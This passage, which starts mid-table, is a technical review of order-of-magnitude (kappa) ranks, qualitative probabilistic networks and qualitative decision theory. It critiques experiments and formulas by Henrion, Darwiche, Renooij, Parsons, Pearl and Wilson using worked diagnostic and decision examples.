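| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 2 | About equal |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 2 | About equal |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 1 | About equal |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.091 | 1 | About equal |
| 300 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0 | Much worse |
| 1,000 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0 | Much worse |

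The team concluded that ranks suit machines and electronic devices, whose parts rarely fail, and perhaps some areas of medicine where each disease has a probability below 1 per cent. In the table, the drop comes where the largest fault probability passes 0.1, so that at least one fault has rank 0 before there is any evidence. That fault then counts as a serious possibility in every car, which may explain the drop. If so, the limit of 0.03 depends on ε and on the spread of probabilities in this network, and would differ in another network.

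The scoring probably contributed too. When faults are common, a car can have several, and the numerical probabilities of the twelve faults may add up to 2 or more. The faults in the plausible set always share a total of exactly 1, so ranks could not have scored as well as the numbers, however good the diagnosis.

### What the score could not detect

The close match at low probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a bad fuel pump, a bad fuel line and a bad distributor produce the same findings, and that the numerical network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The test has one case for each fault, so the three scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 1/3. The average is also 1/3 if the ranks single out the pump, which gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, or if they leave all three faults tied. Whenever faults produce the same findings, the average is the same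 however a method divides its probability among them.

When the only finding is that the car does not start, this holds for the whole test, because all twelve cases contain the same evidence. The average for ranks should therefore be 1/12, or about 0.08, whatever the ranks are. That is well below the reported 0.15, and Henrion and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Drawing the cases at random, so that common faults appear more often, would have removed this problem but exposed another. In the example, a method that reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would then score 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, whereas one that always gives the pump all the probability would score 0.7. The score rewards overconfidence, and the plausible set is overconfident by construction. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) use a similar average in their 1996 paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive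 to imprecision in probabilities?*, and acknowledge that it is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score for reporting one's probabilities honestly. The logarithm of the probability is a proper score, and it would have given the rank method an infinite penalty whenever the true fault fell outside the plausible set.

The low scores with ten findings are partly due to the same design. The test has about the same number of cases for each fault, although some faults are up to a hundred times as common as others in the network. Both methods sensibly favour the common faults, which lowers their scores on this test. This does not bias the comparison much in either direction, but it means that neither curve measures how often a mechanic who followed the method would be right.

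### The gauge reads empty

Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared the order in which the two methods list the faults, which avoids the trouble with scores. They looked at six faults (alternator, battery, fuel pump, petrol, spark plugs and starter) in a car that does not start. They varied whether the gauge reads empty, whether the lights work and whether the engine turns over. The eight resulting patterns of evidence include unusual combinations that the 116 typical cases leave out. They ran the comparison with ε at 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002, and published tables for 0.2 and 0.02.

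At ε = 0.2, ranks and probabilities put the faults in the same order in all eight patterns, if one breaks ties the right way. This is a lenient standard, since a method that tied all six faults would also meet it. But the ranks separated the faults into three to five levels in every pattern, and in five of the eight a single fault ranked as most plausible, always the one with the highest probability.

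At ε = 0.02, the probabilities and the ranks disagree about the most likely fault in three patterns. The gauge reads empty in all three. The probabilities put an empty tank first and a bad fuel pump second, while the ranks put the fuel pump first. When the lights are also dead but the engine turns over, the ranks put the alternator and the battery ahead of the empty tank too, which leaves it fourth.

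The paper traces the change to the table of probabilities for whether the engine starts. At ε = 0.02, "starts" and "does not start" both get rank 0 in four rows, each for a different combination of conditions. At ε = 0.2, every row favours one outcome. For instance, a probability of 0.1 has rank 1 at ε = 0.2 but rank 0 at ε = 0.02. In the four undecided rows, a failure to start is neither surprising nor confirming, so it is weaker evidence.

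The two methods agreed less well on strength of belief than on order. The test of strength used ε = 0.02 and compared ranks calculated from the start with probabilities rounded to ranks at the end. Six faults and eight patterns give 48 comparisons. In 11, the methods disagree about whether a part is working, faulty or undecided, and in 9 more they agree on that but differ in strength. In the three patterns just described, for example, the ranks lead to the belief that there is petrol in the tank, although the gauge reads empty, while the rounded probabilities leave this undecided. In the four patterns where the engine turns over, the ranks lead to the belief that the fuel pump is bad, and the rounded probabilities again leave this undecided.

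Darwiche and Goldszmidt concluded that the precise numbers may not matter much for recommending a repair, because ranks and numerical probabilities agree on the most plausible faults. That is fair for ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.02 a driver who trusted the ranks would replace the pump before filling the tank. Supporters claim that ranks are robust to small changes in the probabilities, but here a different choice of ε was enough to change the diagnosis.

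### Limits of both designs

Each team derived its ranks from the numbers it then compared them with, and treated those numbers as correct. Such a test can measure what rounding loses, but it cannot show that ranks are better. It also provides little evidence about ranks that an expert supplies directly, which is where it matters whether ranks are easier to elicit. Her ranks would have their own errors, but they might still be better than the probabilities she would have given if pressed for a number.

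The test domain was small and suited to ranks. Henrion and colleagues point out that the car network is simple, with short chains, and that somebody should repeat the experiment on many kinds of network. They also ask whether the best ε varies with the domain, which a test on one network cannot show. Their cases use the most likely value of each finding, so none includes a stuck gauge or a battery that fails soon after it is replaced. When evidence conflicts, several moderately improbable explanations compete, and the minimum law has more chances to mislead.

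Neither team tested how rounding affects decisions. Henrion's team expected decisions to be less sensitive to rounding than probabilities are, since two methods can give different probabilities and still lead to the same repair. This is plausible when repairs cost about the same, but less so when one is much more expensive, because the choice then depends on how improbable the fault is.

### Later tests of accuracy

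The two teams also wrote a workshop paper together in 1994. According to the 1996 paper, they found little difference between ranks and numbers in diagnosing machines whose faults have small probabilities. Most later experiments perturbed or rounded the numbers but kept ordinary probability calculations.

The 1996 paper, the best known of these, used three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and drew its test cases at random from a larger network of 365 variables. The researchers added random errors to the logarithms of the odds. At the mildest setting, the typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.91 or 0.09. The average probability of the correct diagnosis fell only modestly, which the researchers took as support for ranks and other qualitative methods.

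The inference is weak because random errors partly cancel out. If the right probability is 0.7, a program that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half has the same average score as one that always gives 0.7. Errors from the minimum law do not cancel, because they all go in the same direction.

Rounding probabilities is closer to what ranks do. In their 2011 workshop paper *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded the probabilities in Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver disease, and tested it on 699 real patients. The network diagnosed 59.5 per cent of them correctly when probabilities were rounded to the nearest hundredth, but only 29.5 per cent when they were rounded to the nearest tenth. Nearly all of the loss of accuracy came from the 19 per cent of probabilities that became 0. When Onisko and Druzdzel replaced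 these zeros with a small positive number, accuracy rose to 58.2 per cent, and it made little difference whether the number was 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001.

In the coarsest version, every probability was either that small number ε or close to 1, much like a network with only ranks 0 and 1. Hepar II then diagnosed 47.9 per cent of patients correctly. Onisko and Druzdzel call the effect of rounding minimal, which seems an understatement for about 80 more wrong diagnoses. Still, a network reduced to "likely" and "unlikely" kept four fifths of its accuracy, which is remarkable. The result supports using coarse inputs but not the minimum law, because the program still added and multiplied in the ordinary way.

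Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, tested random errors again, this time in eight medical networks. Small errors did little harm. Larger errors did the least harm when they made probabilities too extreme and the most when they pushed them towards the middle. This mildly supports the use of ranks, which treat low probabilities as if they were extremely low. The study also gives reason to doubt the scoring method used in the 1990s tests. On Hepar II, the average probability of the correct diagnosis rose as the errors grew, while the order of the most likely diseases changed for individual patients. Onisko and Druzdzel therefore argue for counting correct diagnoses, which the 1994 comparison of scores did not do.

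### Speed and elicitation

Goldszmidt tested the claim about speed in 1995, in *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities*. His algorithm, Predict, uses ranks to find the plausible values of each variable. It is fast because it treats a variable's parents as independent of one another. As a result, it sometimes keeps values that it should rule out, but it never rules out a plausible one. Because it works from causes to effects, it is better suited to forecasting the outcome of a plan than to diagnosis.

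Goldszmidt used Predict to speed up an ordinary probability calculation. For networks with about a hundred variables, the exact answer required some 20 million subproblems and took nine hours on a 1990s workstation. Predict needed about 50 milliseconds to mark the subproblems worth solving, and the computer solved those with the original probabilities. The gain depended on ε:

| ε | Time | Average probability left unaccounted for |
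|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 2 minutes | about 0.5 |
| 0.1 | about 4 minutes | under 0.05 |
| 0.01 | about 6 minutes | under 0.002 |
| Exact calculation | 9 hours | 0 |

With Goldszmidt's method, a smaller ε gave better answers, the reverse of the car experiment. The method uses ranks only to decide which subproblems to skip, and it skips fewer when ε is small. In the car experiment the ranks replaced the numbers, so information was lost when ε was small. An expert still has to supply all the numerical probabilities for Goldszmidt's method, and it helps only where most of the probability lies in a few subproblems. A version of the car network extended over time needed 32 subproblems out of about 36,000, but a standard medical monitoring network needed 72 out of 108, and the exact calculation for it took less than a minute anyway.

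Programmers have kept working on inference with ranks, mostly for default rules. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents a program that computes the ranks of such rules, along with proofs that its output is correct. The proofs guarantee that the program follows the definitions, but not that its conclusions match how often faults occur in real cars.

Go and Anderson first tested the claim about elicitation directly with people in 2026. Across six experiments, they found that students gave ranks reliably and, except in a lottery task, followed the rule that one may not disbelieve both a proposition and its negation. In a task where participants learned from a sequence of events, their ranks followed the true probabilities more closely than their own probability estimates did. This is the best evidence so far that ranks are a natural way to report uncertainty.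 However, the students judged only everyday propositions and games of chance, and none had to supply the dozens of conditional ranks that even a small diagnostic network requires.

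## Networks of signs and ranks

Ranks are simpler than probabilities, but a network needs as many ranks as it would probabilities. If a yes-or-no variable has ten yes-or-no parents, an expert has to judge it under 1,024 combinations of their values. In Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, she only has to give each arrow a sign, which records whether one variable makes another more or less probable. The standard account is *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), but his earlier paper *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, which went online in 2013, already contains the main definitions and proofs.

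### The arithmetic of signs

Suppose that A and B are yes-or-no variables and A is a parent of B. A has a positive influence on B if

P(B | A, x) ≥ P(B | not-A, x)

for every combination x of values of B's other parents. A negative influence reverses the inequality, and a zero influence replaces it with an equality. Every other case gets a question mark, including an influence that is positive for some x and negative for others.

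If A affects C only through B, we can split the probability of C into the cases where B is true and where it is false. This gives

P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)].

Signs therefore multiply along a path, as in ordinary arithmetic:

| Multiply | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
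| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

Where several paths lead to the same variable, their signs add:

| Add | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Renooij, Parsons and Pardieck, in *Using Kappas as Indicators of Strength in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2003), illustrate the weak point with an invented medical example. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they can also change the gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea too. The signs multiply to − × + = − along the typhoid path and to + × + = + along the bacterial path. Their sum is "?", so we cannot tell from the network whether a patient who takes antibiotics is more or less likely to have diarrhoea. Any variable that depends on the diarrhoea would also get a "?".

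The main advantage of signs is speed. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) gives a method in which an observed variable sends its sign to its neighbours, which combine it with the signs they already have and pass on the result. A variable's sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to + or − and then to "?", so the procedure always finishes quickly.

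These messages also have to travel against the arrows, from effects to causes. This works for yes-or-no variables, because an influence between them has the same sign in both directions. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter 2022) shows that this symmetry can fail for variables with more than two values, although researchers had long assumed that it held for all variables. In one example, a probe measures a temperature between 0 and 10 near a space shuttle's fuel tanks. The probe normally reads the temperature exactly, but occasionally it fails and gives a random reading between 5 and 10. A higher temperature always makes high readings more likely. However, a reading of 4.5 guarantees that the temperature is not below 4, while a reading of 6 leaves a small chance that it is. The higher reading is therefore not evidence of a higher temperature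 in the sense that the definition requires. Carter's simplest remedy is to give each variable only two values, such as above and below a critical temperature.

### What signs can settle

Wellman shows how much one can sometimes conclude from signs alone. In one example, a patient may have a disease. Treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and a test gives some indication of the disease but carries its own risk. The doctor can test or not, and can treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one, which gives eight plans. Two of them make no sense because they depend on the result of a test the doctor doesn't perform. Testing and ignoring the result is worse than making the same treatment choice without testing.

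Testing and then treating only the patients who test negative is harder to rule out. An alternative is to skip the test and treat patients at random, with a probability equal to the chance that a sick patient tests negative. Both plans treat sick patients equally often, but the random plan treats healthy patients less often, because they are more likely than sick ones to test negative. It also avoids the risk of the test, so it is the better plan. But choosing at random between treating and not treating can't be better than the better of those two options, so one of them must also be better than treating the patients who test negative.

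That leaves three plans a sensible doctor would choose among: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. The argument uses no numbers. Signs can't narrow the choice further, and Wellman accepts that they do not resolve true trade-offs.

### Attaching ranks to influences

To resolve the antibiotics conflict, Renooij and colleagues add a measure of strength to each sign. The strength of A's influence on B is the size of the difference

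P(B | A, x) − P(B | not-A, x),

which can vary with x. They therefore record an interval of ranks [p, q], chosen so that every such difference is greater than εᵖ⁺¹ and at most ε^q. If ε is 0.1 and the differences range from 0.004 to 0.3, the interval is [2, 0]. These ranks measure influence and not disbelief, so a low rank means a strong influence. A variable with ten parents needs ten signs and ten intervals.

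Three rules combine the strengths:

- Along a path, [p, q] followed by [r, s] gives [p + r + 1, q + s]. The extra 1 comes from multiplying the two lower limits, εᵖ⁺¹ and εʳ⁺¹.
- Two influences with the same sign give [min(p, r), min(q, s)].
- When the signs conflict, the influence with interval [p, q] prevails over the one with [r, s] if p is less than s. The weakest effect it can have is then at least as large as the strongest effect of its rival. If neither prevails, the result is "?".

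In the example, antibiotics have the influence −[1, 0] on typhoid, which has the influence +[2, 0] on diarrhoea, so the combined influence along the typhoid path is −[4, 0]. The influences on the bacterial path are +[4, 3] and +[5, 3], which combine to +[10, 6]. Since 4 is less than 6, the negative influence outweighs the positive one, and antibiotics make diarrhoea less likely. At ε = 0.1, the typhoid path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by more than 0.00001, and the bacterial path raises it by at most 0.000001.

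The example works because its bacterial influences are tiny, at most 0.001 each. With more ordinary numbers the question mark returns. Suppose antibiotics lower the probability of typhoid by 0.34, typhoid raises the probability of diarrhoea by 0.6, and both bacterial influences are 0.2. The typhoid path contributes −0.204 and the bacterial path +0.04. But at ε = 0.1 all four influences have rank 0, so both paths get [1, 0] and neither prevails.

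An older, simpler scheme would settle this case, so a well-chosen boundary between levels can matter more than the number of levels. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1999) divides influences into strong and weak at a cut-off, which it sets at 0.30 for the antibiotics network. (The figure of 0.34 comes from the same paper.) Two strong influences in a row have a combined effect of at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and two weak ones have at most 0.09, so the typhoid path prevails.

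### Three small influences against a larger one

Suppose a medicine affects recovery in four separate ways whose effects add. One raises the probability of recovery by 0.11, and the other three each lower it by 0.09, so the medicine lowers it by 0.16 overall. At ε = 0.1, the positive influence has rank 0 and each negative one has rank 1. By the rule for equal signs, the three negative influences together still have rank 1. The positive influence prevails because it has the lower rank, and the network predicts that the medicine helps.

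That is the result if the positive influence comes last. If it comes earlier, it outweighs one or two of the others, but by so little that its new interval is [∞, 0], and the next negative influence turns the sign into "?". So the answer depends on the order in which the messages arrive.

Making ε infinitesimal would not help here, because the problem again comes from the boundary between ranks. An influence of 1.1ε has rank 0 and one of 0.9ε has rank 1, but three influences of 0.9ε together outweigh one of 1.1ε.

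Renooij and colleagues recognise that small influences can accumulate when ε is an ordinary number, and they offer two corrections. If ε is unknown but at most 0.5, they widen the interval by one rank at each addition. The three negative influences then get [1, 0], the positive one no longer outweighs them, and the result is "?". This method is less informative but never wrong, because adding two equal quantities at most doubles them, and doubling then changes the rank by at most one.

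If ε is known, the correction is made only after a sign has been summed 1/ε times. At ε = 0.1 that is ten times, so three influences of 0.09 would go uncorrected and the network would still recommend the medicine. This shortcut is safe only if p is at least 2 below s. Each opposing influence is then at most a tenth of the smallest value the stronger one can have, so more than ten of them are needed to reverse the sign. The antibiotics example, with 4 against 6, meets this condition.

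The strength of an influence can also differ between the two directions of an arrow, even for yes-or-no variables. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 5 per cent of the healthy. The disease raises the probability of a positive result by 0.85, but a positive result raises the probability of the disease by only about 0.018 compared with a negative one. For messages that go against an arrow, Renooij and colleagues use [∞, 0], which gives no information about strength, unless the expert supplies a second interval. Without a second interval, a path from an effect back to a cause can never outweigh a conflicting path, which is a serious limitation for diagnosis.

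Strengths can also change more often than signs, so the calculation may become slow in a network with many paths. One can cap the number of additions and use [∞, 0] from then on.

### Comparing influences with one another

Simon Parsons, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, had earlier tried to do without a fixed scale. His *Refining reasoning in qualitative probabilistic networks* (1995) compares influences directly, using four relations from a system by P. Dague. One quantity can be negligible next to another, distant from it, comparable to it, or close to it.

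His example is a man who exercises and then falls ill. Illness makes a hospital stay more likely and fitness makes it less likely, so signs alone give "?". Each path contributes the change in the parent's probability multiplied by the strength of the parent's influence. If the two changes are close and the influence of fitness is negligible next to that of illness, the product for illness is far larger, and a hospital stay becomes more likely. A difference described only as "distant" decides the sign if the other factors are close, but not if they are merely comparable.

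This method handles values near the boundary better than ranks do. Because 0.11 and 0.09 are close, it leaves a conflict between them unresolved, whereas ranks place them an order of magnitude apart.

Parsons also considers it an advantage over the kappa calculus that his networks are consistent with probability theory without infinitesimals. This is right for the signs but doubtful for the four relations. One of Dague's axioms makes every quantity comparable to its double, and the others imply that anything comparable to a negligible quantity is also negligible. So after ten doublings, 1,024 negligible influences are still negligible together. Infinitesimals behave this way, but real numbers do not, whatever threshold one sets for negligible. In a later article, *Qualitative Probability and Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, Parsons describes the method as heuristic. The more readily one treats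 small differences as large, the more conflicts the method resolves and the more often it can be wrong.

That article applies the method to variables with more than two values. In an example from fault diagnosis in electricity networks, an alarm is nearly always normal, sometimes delayed, and very rarely in a third state. A line fault is much more probable given either unusual state than given the normal one, but nobody knows which of the two makes it more probable. The influence of a delay therefore has no definite sign, since a delay might make a fault less probable than the third state would. But the third state was so improbable beforehand that learning of a delay mainly rules out the normal state, so a fault becomes more likely.

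### Use in practice

Renooij and colleagues report no test beyond their invented example. Parsons mentions applications of qualitative methods to explanation, diagnosis, engineering design and planning, but the diagnostic ones he cites are the two car experiments, which used ranks without signs. Renooij and colleagues see the networks mainly as a step towards numerical ones, because an expert can check how a network behaves with signs before anyone spends time on its probabilities. If the numbers already exist, one can save them for resolving conflicts between signs, as Liu and Wellman do in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1998). One of their two techniques calculates rough bounds on the probabilities and refines them until the sign is clear.

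Qualitative probabilities suit evidence in court, since lawyers and jurors seldom have exact ones. Keppens's *On Qualitative Probabilities for Legal Reasoning about Evidence* gives the example of a suspect who has a stabbing victim's blood on his clothes and says he was trying to help. Stabbing and helping both make the blood more likely, so both get a plus and the signs cannot distinguish them. Keppens therefore adds Parsons's orders of magnitude. Britain's Forensic Science Service already used a similar scale, calling the support for the prosecution "limited" if the evidence was up to ten times as probable on the prosecution's account as on the defence's, "moderate" up to a hundred times, and so on by powers of ten.

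Recent work tends to extract signs from numerical networks instead of asking experts for them. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) describes a check for whether raising a variable moves a prediction in only one direction. The program makes three copies of the network, gives the variable a higher value in each successive copy, and searches for a case in which the prediction falls and then rises.

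Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, extracted signs from 162 recordings of people, some healthy and some with mild cognitive impairment, who had a minute to name as many words as they could, such as animals or words beginning with F. Software transcribed the recordings and calculated eight measures, including the number of words and the rate of speech. A language model proposed the arrows, and the probabilities came from the data. The resulting signs agreed with all seven influences that clinical experts had listed beforehand. However, the researchers had split each measure into two values at its mean, so almost any difference between the groups produced a plus or a minus. The agreement therefore amounts to seven correct answers to two-way questions, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than "recovers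 expert knowledge" implies.

The program also found nine influences that the experts had not listed. They accepted eight and were unsure about the ninth, which was that impaired speakers use longer words when given a starting letter. The program calculated the strength of each influence it found as an ordinary real number, which it could do because it had the full numerical network.

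## Choosing among actions with orders of magnitude

A factory owner can buy a safety valve for her boiler. Without it, the boiler might explode, which is very unlikely but would cost her far more than the valve. In standard decision theory, she would choose the action with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. But she has no reliable figure for the probability of an explosion, and perhaps none for the damage, so she can only state their orders of magnitude.

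Let the valve cost 1 unit, and let the damage be of the order of 1/ε³ units. If an explosion has rank 2, its probability is of the order of ε², and her expected loss without the valve is of the order of

ε² × 1/ε³ = 1/ε.

When ε is small, this expected loss is much more than the 1 unit the valve costs, so she should buy it. If an explosion has rank 4, her expected loss is of the order of ε⁴ × 1/ε³ = ε, which is negligible compared with the price of the valve, so she should not buy it. If ε is 0.1, the damage is 1,000 units, and the expected loss is 10 units in the first case and 0.1 units in the second.

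### What one ought to do

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (2013, originally 1993) built a decision theory on this arithmetic to explain everyday advice of the form "you ought to do A if C". He takes such advice to mean that someone who learns C can expect much more utility from doing A than from not doing it, where "much more" means a difference of at least a factor of 1/ε.

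Pearl rates a gain of order 1/εⁱ as i, a loss of that order as −i, and any gain or loss of order 1 as 0, where i is a positive whole number. For each level of gain, he subtracts the rank of the outcomes at that level from i. The largest result is n⁺, or 0 if every result is negative. He calculates n⁻ for losses in the same way. The action's rating is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two numbers are equal and above 0. In that case the rating is "ambiguous", because the action might lead to great success or to disaster.

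Without the valve, an explosion of rank 2 gives n⁻ = 3 − 2 = 1, so doing nothing has rating −1. Buying the valve has rating 0, so the owner ought to buy it. If the explosion has rank 4, both actions have rating 0 and the advice to buy the valve no longer applies.

Pearl's example, taken from Boutilier, is "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". Rain from a clear sky has rank 1, and every other combination of clouds, rain and umbrella has rank 0. Standing in the rain without an umbrella is rated −1 and everything else 0. When it is cloudy, getting wet has rank 0, so leaving things to chance is rated −1 and taking the umbrella is rated 0. On a clear day, getting wet has rank 1, n⁻ falls to 0, and there is no reason to take an umbrella. Unfortunately, the same calculation also supports "if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain". Pearl replies that ranks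 do not represent what a person can control, so that information has to come from a causal model.

A model of causes is also necessary because doing something differs from finding it done. In a drought, wet ground is good news for a farmer who finds it that way, since it suggests rain, but it doesn't suggest rain if he has just watered it himself. Pearl gives the example of two robots in a dark room. One advises the other to push the light switch up, hears that it is already up, and then advises pushing it down. Suppose that a switch wired upside down has rank 1. Darkness then suggests a normal switch in the down position, so pushing it up should bring light. If the switch is already up, it must be wired upside down, so pushing it down will bring light. This last step assumes that switches do not normally rewire themselves, and Pearl gives any such unexplained change a rank of at least 1.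 Without that assumption, the robot would return to its original belief that the switch is normal and expect the push to achieve nothing.

### Extended numbers and a reference event

Wilson published his calculus two years after Pearl's theory, partly to give that theory a firmer basis. The calculus uses the same extended numbers (ratios of polynomials in ε) as his logic of small probabilities. Again, ε stands for the unknown probability of a reference event, which the agent picks and keeps for the whole problem.

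She can then work out what any other extended probability means through a series of thought experiments. An event has probability ε² if it is as likely as two independent events both happening, each as likely as the reference event. For a sum, she imagines two mutually exclusive events. For a difference or a ratio, she imagines one event that implies another. The difference is the probability that the second event happens without the first, and the ratio is the probability of the first given the second. The choice of reference event is arbitrary, but it settles which infinitesimal she means.

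Bets do the same for utilities. A prize is worth r units if she is just willing to accept a bet that costs her 1 unit with probability r/(r + 1) and otherwise wins the prize, because the expected result is then

−r/(r + 1) + r × 1/(r + 1) = 0.

If the prize is worth 1/ε, the probability of winning is ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than the probability of the reference event. So she would accept an almost certain loss of 1 unit for that small chance of winning.

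### Adding and comparing signed orders

The calculus keeps only the sign and the order of each extended number. To multiply two values, one multiplies their signs and adds their exponents. To add them, one keeps the value of the larger order, and equal orders give three cases:

| Values of equal order | Sum |
|---|---|
| Two gains of order 1/ε² | Gain of order 1/ε² |
| Two losses of order 1/ε² | Loss of order 1/ε² |
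| A gain and a loss of order 1/ε² | Ambiguous, at most of order 1/ε² |

An ambiguous sum can be positive, negative or zero, and it can be much smaller than its parts. For example, 3/ε² − 2/ε² is 1/ε², but (1/ε² + 1) − 1/ε² is only 1. Unlike Pearl, Wilson records an ambiguous value's order as well as its ambiguity.

One value is greater than another if the difference between them is definitely positive. Wilson proves that, under this rule, the calculus ranks one option strictly above another if and only if the first has the higher expected utility under every assignment of extended probabilities and utilities that fits the stated orders.

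For real values of ε, the guarantee holds only when ε is below some threshold, as in Wilson's logic of small probabilities. If the valve costs 50 units instead of 1, its cost is still of order 1, so the calculus still favours buying it when an explosion has rank 2. But if the expected loss is exactly 1/ε, it exceeds 50 only when ε is below 0.02.

Requiring every compatible assignment to agree can also be too strict. Suppose an explosion has rank 4 and the factory's ordinary profit is of order 1. Without the valve, the owner expects a gain of order 1 less a loss of order ε, which is still a gain of order 1. With the valve, she expects a gain and a loss that are both of order 1, so the sign of the total is ambiguous. The calculus now has no preference, although it favoured keeping the money before we counted a profit that she makes either way. The profit does not cancel out because the theorem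 allows it to be large in one option and small in the other.

### Correcting Pearl's formula

Wilson found that Pearl's formula can misjudge the size of an expected utility. Suppose a venture can bring either a gain of order 1/ε⁴ or a loss of order 1/ε³, both of rank 0. Then n⁺ is 4 and n⁻ is 3, so Pearl's formula gives 4 − 3 = 1, which stands for a gain of order 1/ε. But 1/ε⁴ − 1/ε³ is of order 1/ε⁴. If ε is 0.1, the difference is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, while the formula's result corresponds to about 10. Subtracting the exponents gives the order of the gain divided by the loss, not the order of their difference.

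The mistake can change a decision. A certain gain of order 1/ε² has rating 2, so it would beat the venture. With equal chances and ε at 0.1, the original rule would choose a gain of 100 over an average gain of 4,500. Wilson's amended rule rates an action n⁺ if n⁺ is larger and −n⁻ if n⁻ is larger. Pearl derived his theory using only the ratings −1, 0 and 1, for which the two rules agree.

Pearl's single label for every ambiguous case also discards information. Suppose one option leads to a gain or a loss of order 1/ε², both at rank 0, while another is a certain loss of order 1/ε⁵. Pearl's rule rates the first "ambiguous" and the second −5, so it cannot determine which is better. In Wilson's calculus the first option is better, because it is at worst a loss of order 1/ε². With ε at 0.1, the choice is between gaining or losing about 100 and certainly losing about 100,000.

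Pearl suggested that one could take a risk-averse attitude and rate an ambiguous action as low as the loss it risks, since people often give advice such as "invest in something safer" to avoid this kind of situation. The first option would then rate −2, which beats −5. But this comparison does not require choosing an attitude to risk, because an optimist and a pessimist would both prefer the first option.

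The problem also affects the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do A given C, and also given not-C, then you ought to do A without finding out which is true. Pearl lists this as one of the few general principles about "ought" that his theory preserves. Suppose that a farmer can switch to another crop. In a wet summer, switching raises his gain from order 1/ε to order 1/ε², and in a dry summer it cuts his loss from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε². So he ought to switch given either kind of summer. But if both kinds have rank 0, the value of switching is ambiguous, and Pearl's rule cannot put it above keeping the present crop. So the principle, which holds with Pearl's three ratings, can fail with more. Under Wilson's calculus he ought to switch, since a value that is ambiguous at order 1/ε² is better than a loss of order 1/ε³.

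Pearl's ratings also cannot distinguish a gain of order 1 from a loss of order 1, or represent anything smaller. If an explosion has rank 4, both of the factory owner's actions are rated 0, so the theory gives her no reason to save the price of the valve. Wilson's calculus does give her a reason, because it compares a loss of order ε with a loss of order 1.

### Small risks that never add up

Suppose the factory has 200 pipes. Each burst has rank 4 and would cause damage of order 1/ε³. A single safety system that costs 1 unit would protect all the pipes. By the minimum law, "some pipe bursts" also has rank 4, so the expected loss is of order ε and the owner should not buy the system. But if ε is 0.1, each burst has a probability of 0.0001 and costs 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 0.1 units per pipe and 20 units for all 200. She could reasonably ignore the risk from any one pipe, but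 she should buy the system to protect them all.

A defender of the calculus can answer that the owner has treated 0.1 as if it were much smaller. With exact extended numbers, the expected loss from the pipes is 200ε, which is below 1 unit only if ε is less than 0.005. Wilson proposes recording, with each inference, the range of real values of ε for which it is valid, so that people can see how small they are assuming ε to be. The owner would then notice that 0.1 lies outside the range. But finding the range requires the number 200, which the orders of magnitude were meant to make unnecessary.

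He offers the same remedy for the implication that a person should bet against a proposition with a very small probability at any finite odds. He also admits that his logic requires anyone representing two very small values to state their exact ratio. He suggests adding several infinitesimals that cannot be compared with one another, which would let the person leave the ratio open.

Sequential decisions have the same problem with sums. *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (Bonet and Pearl, 2013) studies problems in which an agent chooses an action at every step, incurs a cost, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the lowest expected total cost. If every step has a cost of order 1, routes of three steps and a hundred steps both have a total cost of order 1. According to Bonet and Pearl, the order-of-magnitude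 version of the usual equation for expected total cost therefore gives nearly all states the same value, so the agent cannot tell good actions from bad ones.

Their solution is to turn the ranks back into polynomials in ε and calculate with those. If five states have ranks 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5, their probabilities become

| Rank | Probability of each state |
|---|---|
| 0, two states | ½(1 − ε − ε⁵) |
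| 1, two states | ½(ε − ε⁵) |
| 5, one state | 2ε⁵ |

These add up to exactly 1, and each has the right order. Bonet and Pearl then apply value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's future cost. The limit of such a process is not always one of Wilson's fractions, so Bonet and Pearl extend his numbers with infinite series in ε and prove that the method converges if the agent discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step, the short route costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the long one almost 10, so the agent can now tell them apart. The method also works if the agent does not know which state it is in and has only ranks over the possible states, which it updates by Spohn's rules.

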